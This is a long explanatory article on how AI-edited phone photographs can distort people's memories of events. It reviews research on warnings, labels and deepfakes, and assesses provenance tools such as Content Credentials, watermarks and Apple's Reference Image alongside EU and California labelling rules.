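A badly worded interactive label could also do harm. The viewer may take a leading question such as "Was she really smiling?" as a hint, whereas "What do you remember about her expression?" prompts the comparison without suggesting the answer.

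### Warnings that come after the misinformation

Psychologists were testing warnings long before AI labels existed, and they measured memory directly. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, combined 25 studies in which people witnessed an event, received misleading details, and heard a warning just before the memory test. Eight of the papers allowed a full comparison of people who had and had not received a warning:

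| Details in the test | Correct without a warning | Correct with a warning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted by misinformation | 51.5% | 63.3% | +11.8 points |
| Not contradicted | 74.7% | 71.4% | −3.3 points |

The warning cut the gap between the two kinds of detail from 23.2 percentage points to 8.1, about a third of its original size. Blank and Launay also calculate that 43% of the effect remained, by dividing one odds ratio (1.47) by another (3.40). The percentage points are a better measure of how well warnings worked. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, so dividing the ratios would suggest that 29% of the effect remained even after a perfect warning.

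The newest review, *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, pools 480 studies with 59,079 participants and also finds that warnings given after misinformation significantly reduce its effect. But results varied so much between studies that the misinformation effect may be several related effects. Results also varied in Blank and Launay's review, where warnings ranged from having no effect to eliminating the misinformation effect.

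Some of the improvement may not be recovered memory, because on a two-choice test a person who stops trusting the yield sign will pick the stop sign even without remembering it. But about 40% of the results on memory for original details came from tests where people had to recall the answer themselves, and warnings helped about as much on those tests.

These warnings resemble a police officer's caution more than a label on a phone. Before taking a statement from the husband at the street fair, an officer could tell him that pictures he has seen since may differ from what happened, and ask him to rely on his own memory of the street. A similar warning in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* reduced how often people accepted false details on a recognition test, but nobody gives one when a family reminisces at dinner.

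The delays were also short. In 17 of Blank and Launay's 25 papers, at least some participants took the test within 15 minutes of receiving the misinformation, and only one paper had a delay as long as five weeks. The reviewers found no clear sign that warnings work less well after a longer delay, but they had little evidence about the delays of months or years that matter for a photo library.

### Warnings that come first

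People usually see a label before or along with the picture, when it can still affect how they look at it. In a 1982 experiment that Blank and Launay describe, Edith Greene, Marlene Flynn and Elizabeth Loftus told some participants that an inexperienced police cadet had written the misleading report. This mild warning reduced the misinformation effect only when people heard it before reading the report, and even then it did not eliminate the effect.

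An early warning may help because people examine the new information more critically and notice where it conflicts with what they saw. But they may later forget the warning. BBC Science Focus compares a memory's source to a tag that can fade while the rest of the memory remains. For example, a guest who reads the label "Smile added" on a photo in June may remember only the smile by December.

People may also forget edits they made themselves. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people developed ideas with or without a chatbot and later tried to recall which parts had come from AI. When they had used AI either to come up with an idea or to elaborate on it, but not both, their odds of correctly attributing the elaboration fell by more than 60%. Participants also overestimated how well they had done. The study involved writing rather than photo editing, but it is the nearest evidence for the MIT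 team's expectation that people will forget their own edits. A label that stays with the picture should therefore protect people better than a notice that appears only during editing.

### Why a specific warning may work better

A specific warning narrows the search to a particular detail, while a general one leaves a person to search a whole memory for an error that may not be there. In a 1993 experiment, Daniel Wright told participants that the account they had just read contained one incorrect fact, and that the woman in the slides had not had cereal with her breakfast. After this warning, the misinformation effect almost disappeared.

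Blank and Launay found no significant difference between vague and specific warnings, but the comparison was weak because only two of the papers they reviewed covered warnings that named the false detail. In one of the two, by Eakin and colleagues, a sizable misinformation effect remained. Eakin's team attributed it to retrieval blocking, in which the false detail interferes with recalling the true one. A label that reads "Smile added" could cause the same problem because it reminds the viewer of the smile. "Smile added; her expression was neutral" also gives the viewer the true detail to remember instead.

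The best results came from three studies in which researchers explained why the misleading details were there, as in a debriefing. No significant misinformation effect remained, although the advantage over other warnings was borderline in a stricter analysis. Murphy and colleagues also debriefed participants with a full explanation in their experiment on homemade political deepfakes, and in a follow-up with 300 people they found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. But these researchers knew exactly which details were false, and a relative who receives an edited photograph usually doesn't.

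General warnings can also make people doubt accurate memories. The 3.3-point loss in Blank and Launay's review was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. If it is real, a warning about a whole collection does more good than harm only when misinformation has contradicted more than about 22% of the details. The share in a phone library would usually be far lower. In the earlier invented example, 20 of 1,000 photographs had an edit that could matter, so a warning about the whole library would probably cause more errors than it prevented. Labelling only those 20 would avoid most of that harm.

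### Experiments with AI labels

The largest experiments on AI labels measured belief. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI images. Participants then did an unrelated task and rated how much they believed the posts' claims. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect, and a "manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27. The strongest label, which identified the image as AI-generated and warned that it could mislead people, lowered belief by 0.34.

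Wording evidently matters, and "enhanced" is milder than any of these labels. But the participants had never seen what really happened, so while a label could make them more doubtful, it couldn't help them remember the real events.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) compared general and specific warnings. In one of its three experiments, people watched a real or deepfake video of a fictional official admitting to taking a bribe. Some first read a reminder that deepfakes exist, and others read that this video was a deepfake. The table shows how many judged the official guilty because of the video.

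| Warning | Deepfake video | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| General | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Specific | 47.1% | 65.8% |

The specific warning was much better at convincing people that the video was fake, but average ratings of the official's guilt were about the same after either warning. In another of the experiments, 52 people saw the specific warning and agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of them still relied on the video to find him guilty.

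Both warnings also had a drawback when the video was real. The general one significantly lowered guilt ratings, and the specific one, which was false in that case, persuaded some people that the video was fake. The groups had only 34 to 40 people each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that participants may have treated the video as a clue in a made-up story.

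Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found much the same in two experiments with 1,250 people each. In a deepfake video, a witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A specific warning, shown for at least five seconds, made viewers less inclined to blame him, but they still blamed him more than people who never saw the video. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports a similar result for politicians' reputations, which fact-checks did not fully restore. There is less evidence outside politics and crime.

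Spearing and Norgard's team suggest that the warning left a gap because participants who rejected the accusation had no other driver to blame. Someone who saw the bride's neutral face may already remember an alternative. For someone who doesn't, the original photograph can provide one.

Studies of written material show that it helps to correct the specific error. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) compared a simple disclaimer, an advance warning meant to lower trust in AI, and a later correction of a misleading article. The 2026 deepfake paper describes an experiment of this kind in which a warning that AI makes errors did not reduce the article's influence on its own, but eliminated it when combined with a correction.

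The closest evidence on memory is the police-report study by Spearing and colleagues, in which people read the AI-generated report a day after the accurate summary. The two safeguards were actively searching the report for errors and watching body-camera footage. Spearing and colleagues call them "largely effective" in the journal abstract, which is more favorable than the conference abstract. By contrast, just attributing a summary to AI made no difference in the Georgetown experiment, according to Neuroscience News.

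Both safeguards do much more than a label. One makes people compare the report with what they remember, and the other gives them a better record. This supports showing people the original photograph, or at least asking them to compare the edited one with their memory. But few people will search a family album for errors as carefully as study participants who are told to.

### Media-literacy training

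Pataranutaporn and colleagues also recommend more media-literacy programs to teach people how common AI-altered media is and how to evaluate it critically. Such training can help people recognize misinformation, which is its usual purpose. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* (Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu, 2025) compared specific tips for spotting AI images with general tips and no tips, and found that the specific tips helped. Tech Policy Press' *A policy playbook to inoculate the public against AI text falsehoods* describes a review in which brief explanations and accuracy prompts lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations.

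Neither result concerns memory. To benefit from such training, a wedding guest would have to suspect a picture a friend sent her, work out that the smile had been edited in, and recall the face she saw. A group picture that combines several real frames may contain no visible mistake. Training that makes people suspicious of every photograph could also lead them to reject accurate ones, as general warnings do.

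Teaching people how memory reconstructs events, as the MIT researchers suggest, may be more useful than teaching them to spot fakes. Someone who understands this process might realize that a photograph that has hung on the wall for five years can't independently confirm a memory it helped to shape, and might look for the original. The successful explanations in the warning studies made similar points, but participants heard them minutes before the test, so there is little reason to expect the same benefit from a school lesson ten years earlier.

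### A test for phone photographs

Researchers could settle much of this with a staged event, such as a small street fair with actors, where they know exactly what happened. Participants would take pictures on their phones and receive an album of 24 of them a week later. The researchers would have edited 12, for example by changing an expression or removing a bystander, and left the other 12 alone. They would then assign people at random to four versions of the album:

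| Version | What accompanies an edited picture | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| No label | Nothing | How many errors the edits cause, which the MIT experiment couldn't separate from the label's effect |
| General label | "Edited with AI" | Whether it helps to know that there was an edit |
| Exact description | "AI removed a man standing by the stall" | Whether it helps to know what changed |
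| Original alongside | The unedited picture | Whether people benefit from seeing the evidence |

Another group would attend the fair but never see the album, to measure ordinary forgetting. Half of each group would answer questions right after viewing the album and the other half six months later, with no labels in view. Each person should be tested only once, because an early test could strengthen or distort the memories.

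If people who saw labels became less accurate about the 12 unaltered pictures, or answered "unsure" more often, the labels would be undermining good memories. Labeling software will also make mistakes. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels that included a survey of 1,354 people, examined the effect of missing or wrong labels. A second round of the fair experiment could do the same.

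Participants should also explain how they know each answer. Someone who says a man stood by the stall may remember him, or may only remember reading the description. Either is good enough for a family history, but a court would need to know which it was.

The MIT results suggest roughly how many participants a study of labels would need. Edited stills caused 1.5 additional errors out of 12, and individual scores varied by about 1.9. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a label that prevents half of those errors, researchers would need about 100 people in each group at each test, or roughly 1,000 in all. For a label as weak as Wittenberg's "AI-generated" one, they would need about 800 per group. Even these numbers could be too low, since edits may mislead fewer people about an event they attended. A cheaper online version with strangers' photographs would be a sensible first step.

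If people with the general label made as many errors as people with none, phone makers would have little reason to offer it as protection for memory. If the exact description reduced errors on the day but not six months later, the phone would need to display it every time someone opened the picture. If only the original reduced errors, the most useful feature would be a button that shows it.

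## Provenance records and preserved originals

A button that shows the original picture works only if the phone still stores that picture. Provenance records document where a file came from and how software changed it, but they seldom contain more than a thumbnail of an earlier version, so a phone can have a complete record of an edit without a copy of what the edit removed.

### How Content Credentials work

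Content Credentials follow a standard from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes how Google built them into the Pixel 10, whose camera app attaches them to every JPEG it takes. Suppose the woman at the street fair had one of these phones.

1. When she takes the picture, the phone computes a hash, a short code calculated from the image data. Changing a single pixel would produce a different hash. The phone puts the hash in a record that also describes how it captured the picture, and signs the record with a secret key stored in its security chip.
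2. When she erases the three men in Google Photos, the app adds an entry for the edit, computes a hash of the new picture and signs the updated record. The entry for the capture stays in the history.
3. When someone opens the file in an app that supports the standard, the app recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. It also checks that each signature came from software that a recognized authority has certified.

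If somebody altered the picture without adding an entry, the hashes would no longer match, and Google Photos would show an error.

The woman has to open the photo's "About" panel and scroll to "How this was made" to see its history. According to Google's help page, an ordinary Pixel 10 photo has the line "Media captured with a camera", and one with something erased has "Edited with AI tools". Cropping counts as a non-AI edit. Her husband couldn't learn from either line that three men are missing, and the web version of Google Photos doesn't show these labels.

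### Where the record gets lost

The record can be incomplete from the start. If the woman's phone doesn't support Content Credentials, Google Photos adds them when she saves an AI edit, so the signed history begins with the edit and doesn't cover the picture before it. Google also warns that the app doesn't always sign or maintain credentials offline.

The record can also be lost when the woman sends the picture to her husband. If she shares it through Google Photos, the record goes with it. But many messaging apps shrink pictures and discard the attached information, partly to save data and partly to avoid revealing where a photo was taken. Her husband doesn't know about the edit, and his copy would then look like any other picture. The record would remain with the woman, who already knows the picture was edited.

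When someone posts the picture online, the platform may remove whatever is left of its provenance record. gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026) describes this as a common problem. A screenshot also loses the record, because it is a new file with no link to the original.

Independent tests have found that platforms often fail to label AI-generated material. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real, in a notice inside the description. The same autumn, the publication Indicator posted more than 500 AI-generated images and videos and found labels on only about 30% of them. Both tests are over a year old and used fully generated material, so they can't show how often an edited family photo keeps its provenance record when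 sent in a group chat.

### Metadata and watermarks

Ordinary metadata consists of text fields in the file, such as the date, camera model and location. Google Photos used one metadata format, IPTC, to note AI edits before it added Content Credentials. Anyone can rewrite these fields with free software, and they carry no signature that would reveal the change.

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. Google's SynthID makes slight changes to an image that people can't see but a detector can find, and these changes often survive compression or a screenshot. Google made its SynthID Detector generally available worldwide, in English, in October 2026, according to ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、AIコンテンツ識別ツール「SynthID Detector」一般提供* (2026).

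If the husband ran his copy through the detector and it found a watermark, he would know that AI had generated or edited the picture, but not what had changed. He would learn even less from a negative result, since plenty of editing software doesn't add SynthID.

### Apple's "digital negative"

Apple took a different approach with the iPhone 18 Pro, released in September 2026. Its new Reference mode produces a second, signed picture that the owner can compare with the edited one. Gregory (2026) explains the process in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*. His organization, WITNESS, helped build similar tools for human rights work, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

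In Reference mode, the camera sensor signs its raw data before any software processes it. The phone adds signed details such as the zoom and limits on when the owner could have taken the picture. The owner can later send this "negative" to Apple's servers, which check the signatures, do only the processing needed to make the image viewable, and sign the resulting Reference Image. The owner can edit the ordinary photo freely, and the Reference Image still shows what the sensor captured.

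This is the most promising of the new features for memory, because the owner can see the missing men instead of just reading that AI edited something. But Apple (2026) made the mode opt-in, and a parent photographing her daughter has no reason to expect a robbery. Apple did not offer capture in the EU or China at launch. The phone also deletes the raw negative 30 days after developing it unless the owner saves it, although the developed Reference Image remains.

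Apple also checks for fraud by using AI to judge whether the raw data looks like it came from one of its sensors. If pictures from one camera differ too much from the expected pattern, Apple can revoke every Reference Image from that sensor. This protects against a compromised camera, but a mistaken revocation could discredit years of genuine photographs.

### Which originals survive

When someone edits a photo on a phone, the phone usually keeps the original. The owner can still lose it by deleting it to free up space or by exporting only the edited version to a new device. A relative who receives only the edited version has no original to go back to.

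Preserving an original is harder when the phone edits a picture as it is taken. If the phone saves only the blended picture from Auto Best Take, or only the version with details added by AI-assisted zoom, there is no original to go back to. A reliable archive would need the source frames, or at least the one that contributed most to the result.

The table shows what the main phone makers offer in late 2026.

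| Maker | Provenance information | Original after a later edit |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Content Credentials on Pixel 10 photos and on AI edits in Google Photos | Owner can revert |
| Samsung | Content Credentials on AI-edited pictures since the Galaxy S25, plus a small visible mark | Edit saved as a copy |
| Apple | Reference Image on the iPhone 18 Pro; SynthID promised for most edited images by the end of 2026 | Owner can revert |

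Platforms also vary in whether they show provenance information. Google displays Content Credentials in Lens, Images and Circle to Search, according to BGR's *Google's Pixel 10 Is Loaded With AI Photo Features*. TikTok and LinkedIn have used Content Credentials to label some AI content, and Meta has used similar signals for its "AI info" labels. A platform can use a provenance record to choose a label and still remove the record from the copy that users download.

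### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that certified software signed this history and that nobody has changed the file since, but it can't show that the history is complete or that the scene wasn't staged. If the woman had asked the three men to step aside before she took the picture, the photograph would show an empty sidewalk and its record would still be complete and accurate.

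Someone could also photograph a screen displaying a fake, and the sensor would accurately record the light from the screen. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection to Apple's system. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud check tests for this trick, which makers of specialist camera apps have guarded against for some time.

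Signing systems can fail too. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated image that passed verification as an unedited Pixel photograph. A signature is still good evidence in an ordinary dispute, where few people would bother to forge one, but a court shouldn't treat it as conclusive when the stakes are high and one side controlled the phone.

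A file's signature can't show whether a memory is accurate. The file would be the same whether the husband saw the street clearly and remembers it well or remembers only the picture. Genuine photographs can also mislead, like the unaltered class pictures that made a false story about a school prank more convincing.

### Europe's marking and labelling rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and divides duties between the companies that provide AI systems and the organizations that use them. Providers must mark AI-generated or manipulated images in a form that software can detect. For systems on the market before that date, the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026).

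The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Under the code, most content should carry both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026). Using both makes sense for the husband's copy, since the watermark may survive a messaging app that discards the metadata. Providers who follow the code must also offer a detection tool, normally free, and delete submitted files immediately after checking them. By February 2027, they must make their watermark detectors work together, so he wouldn't have to try each company's tool in turn.

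Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake has a separate duty to label it visibly. The Act's definition covers manipulated images of real people, places or events that would falsely appear authentic, so it could include the edited street. A travel company that used the picture in an advertisement would probably have to label it, but the woman wouldn't, because she edited it for private use. The law therefore requires a hidden mark in her photo but doesn't require anyone to tell her husband about the edit.

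The exception for minor edits covers standard editing that doesn't change substance or meaning, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. The law firm Covington reports that the Commission's May draft exempted noise reduction and small color adjustments, but not object removal, face alteration or adding color to black-and-white pictures. PhotoWorkout's *The EU’s Final AI-Label Rules Are Here* (2026) describes much the same division in the final guidelines.

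This is close to the distinction between appearance and content edits that matters for memory, and the hard cases are similar too. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, a 2024 paper, argued that it was unclear how Google's Best Take fitted the exception. When a phone swaps one real smile for another, the edit might seem routine, but a court might need to know which frame each face came from.

The rules do little for existing archives, because they don't require anyone to mark content made before 2 August 2026. Providers and professional users who break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

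### California's later rules for platforms and cameras

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, has a similar aim. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved its start to 2 August 2026. The act applies to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must offer a free detection tool, let users add a visible label, and put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create.

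The amendment also requires large online platforms, from January 2027, to let users inspect standard provenance data, and bars them from knowingly removing it if keeping it is technically feasible. From January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state must build in a hidden disclosure about the device and the time of capture. It must be on by default, and users must have a choice about including it.

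The platform rule could do the most for relatives who receive edited pictures, because it applies where records most often disappear. It covers social media, file-sharing, search and "mass messaging" services with more than two million monthly users. The husband received his copy through a private family chat, and it is uncertain whether that counts as mass messaging.

California's law has no detailed exception for standard editing, as Europe's does. Depending on the duty, it covers content that AI created, altered or substantially altered. The compulsory hidden disclosure applies to content the AI system "created". Erasing three men from a real photograph clearly alters it, but it is less clear that the system created the resulting picture. A company that works in both places will probably find it simplest to mark every generative edit.

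### What the researchers proposed and what others added

The MIT team mostly proposes ways to warn people and catch fakes. Besides more active labels and media-literacy programs, Pataranutaporn and colleagues want social media platforms and news aggregators to scan for and flag manipulated content. They would require political campaigns to disclose their use of AI, and would train judges, lawyers and police to recognize signs of manipulation, with regular updates as the technology changes.

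The remedies the researchers list fit political misinformation better than family photographs. A scanner that flags every AI edit would flag most vacation photos that people have touched up, and rules for political campaigns don't apply to a husband and wife. The researchers' crime-scene example depends on a filter that doesn't keep the original, but they don't list keeping originals as a remedy.

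Commentators filled part of this gap in October 2026. A gen-ai.news digest connected the experiment to Content Credentials but noted that adoption was uneven and few consumers knew about them. Yildirim put more hope in training people to spot deepfakes, although she cited studies in which people did about as well as chance and acknowledged that no method is foolproof. Provenance records are the better suggestion for a photo library because they don't rely on people noticing errors, which may not be visible.

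### Privacy, cost and suspicion

A record that proves where a picture came from might also expose the person who took it. If a phone signed every photo with the same key, someone could link a picture posted anonymously to one posted under a real name. Google avoids this by using each key and certificate for only one image. Apple puts the same company signature on all Reference Images and doesn't need location data, but InfoQ reports concern that the promised anonymity depends on Apple's own cloud.

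Keeping the original creates a different privacy problem because it preserves what people sometimes erase for good reasons, such as a stranger, a house number or a former partner. A sensible design would keep the original on the owner's device, leave it out of shared copies by default, and let the owner delete it permanently after a clear warning.

Keeping originals takes little of a modern phone's storage. Two hundred photographs of about 3 megabytes each would take up 600 megabytes. Signed capture, however, requires newer hardware, and the iPhone 18 Pro starts at $1,199. Cheaper phones may eventually get similar features, but for several years people who can afford recent models will tend to be best able to prove that their photographs are genuine.

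The most serious objection is that people may start to distrust files without credentials. Lynch and Hanna point out that labelling only AI content leads people to assume that everything unlabelled is real. They prefer to separate media with verifiable proof of its history from media without it. This corrects that assumption but could encourage distrust of genuine pictures, because the group without proof includes nearly every photograph from before 2025 and every picture sent through a messaging app that removes credentials.

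How strongly missing credentials suggest deception depends on how many genuine pictures have them. In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 photographs, 20 are deceptively altered and have no credentials. If only 10% of the 980 genuine ones have intact credentials, 902 pictures lack them, and about 2.2% of those are deceptive, hardly more than the 2% in the whole collection. If 90% of the genuine ones have intact credentials, only 118 pictures lack them, and 17% of those are deceptive. Today is much closer to the first case, so a missing record is poor grounds for suspicion. If credentials become common, a missing record could be a fair reason to ask questions, though most of the 118 pictures in the second case are still genuine.

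Labels can also cast suspicion on genuine pictures. In 2024, Meta labeled real photographs "Made with AI" because editing software had recorded minor AI retouching. After photographers complained, Meta changed the wording to "AI info" and later, for pictures that AI had edited but not generated, moved the label into a menu. That was fairer to the photographers but made the label easier to miss on pictures with important changes.

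### Matching the safeguard to the use

The table rates how well each safeguard works for a family keeping photographs and for a court that may later need them. The ratings for reminding the owner are judgments based on the evidence about warnings, because no one has tested how these features affect memory.

| Safeguard | Reminding the owner | Preserving the archive | Questioning a witness | Authenticating a file |
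|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Some help if it describes the change | Little | Alerts the officer to an edit | Weak, because anyone can crop it out |
| Content Credentials | Little, because people rarely open them | Good if the record stays attached | Can show when someone edited the picture | Strong if intact |
| Watermark | Little | Shows AI use but not what is missing | Can expose an edit in a received copy | Useful if found, weak if absent |
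| Ordinary original | Strong | Strong | Strong | Moderate, and needs a witness or other support |
| Apple Reference Image | Strong | Strong for the few photos it covers | Strong | Strongest |
| Detection software | Little | Little | A reason to look further | Weak by itself |

For a family, an unedited copy is more useful than any cryptographic signature. The grandmother's daughter can see the walking frame in the dim original, and she is unlikely to suspect her own son of forging it. Phone makers could help by keeping the original by default and putting a comparison button next to the edited picture, with a short description such as "AI removed a walking frame".

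Signatures matter when a picture has to be authenticated in a lawsuit, because the other side has a reason to doubt the family's word. Even then, a signed record of the edited picture would show only that someone had edited it. The defense in the robbery case would still need the original to see the three men.

An officer questioning the husband could use both. After recording his account, the officer could compare his copy with the original on his wife's phone and check when she made the edit. If she made it after he gave his statement, the edited picture can't have influenced what he said. If she made it before, the officer still has to ask the husband when he looked at it, because Content Credentials record changes to a file, not who has seen it.
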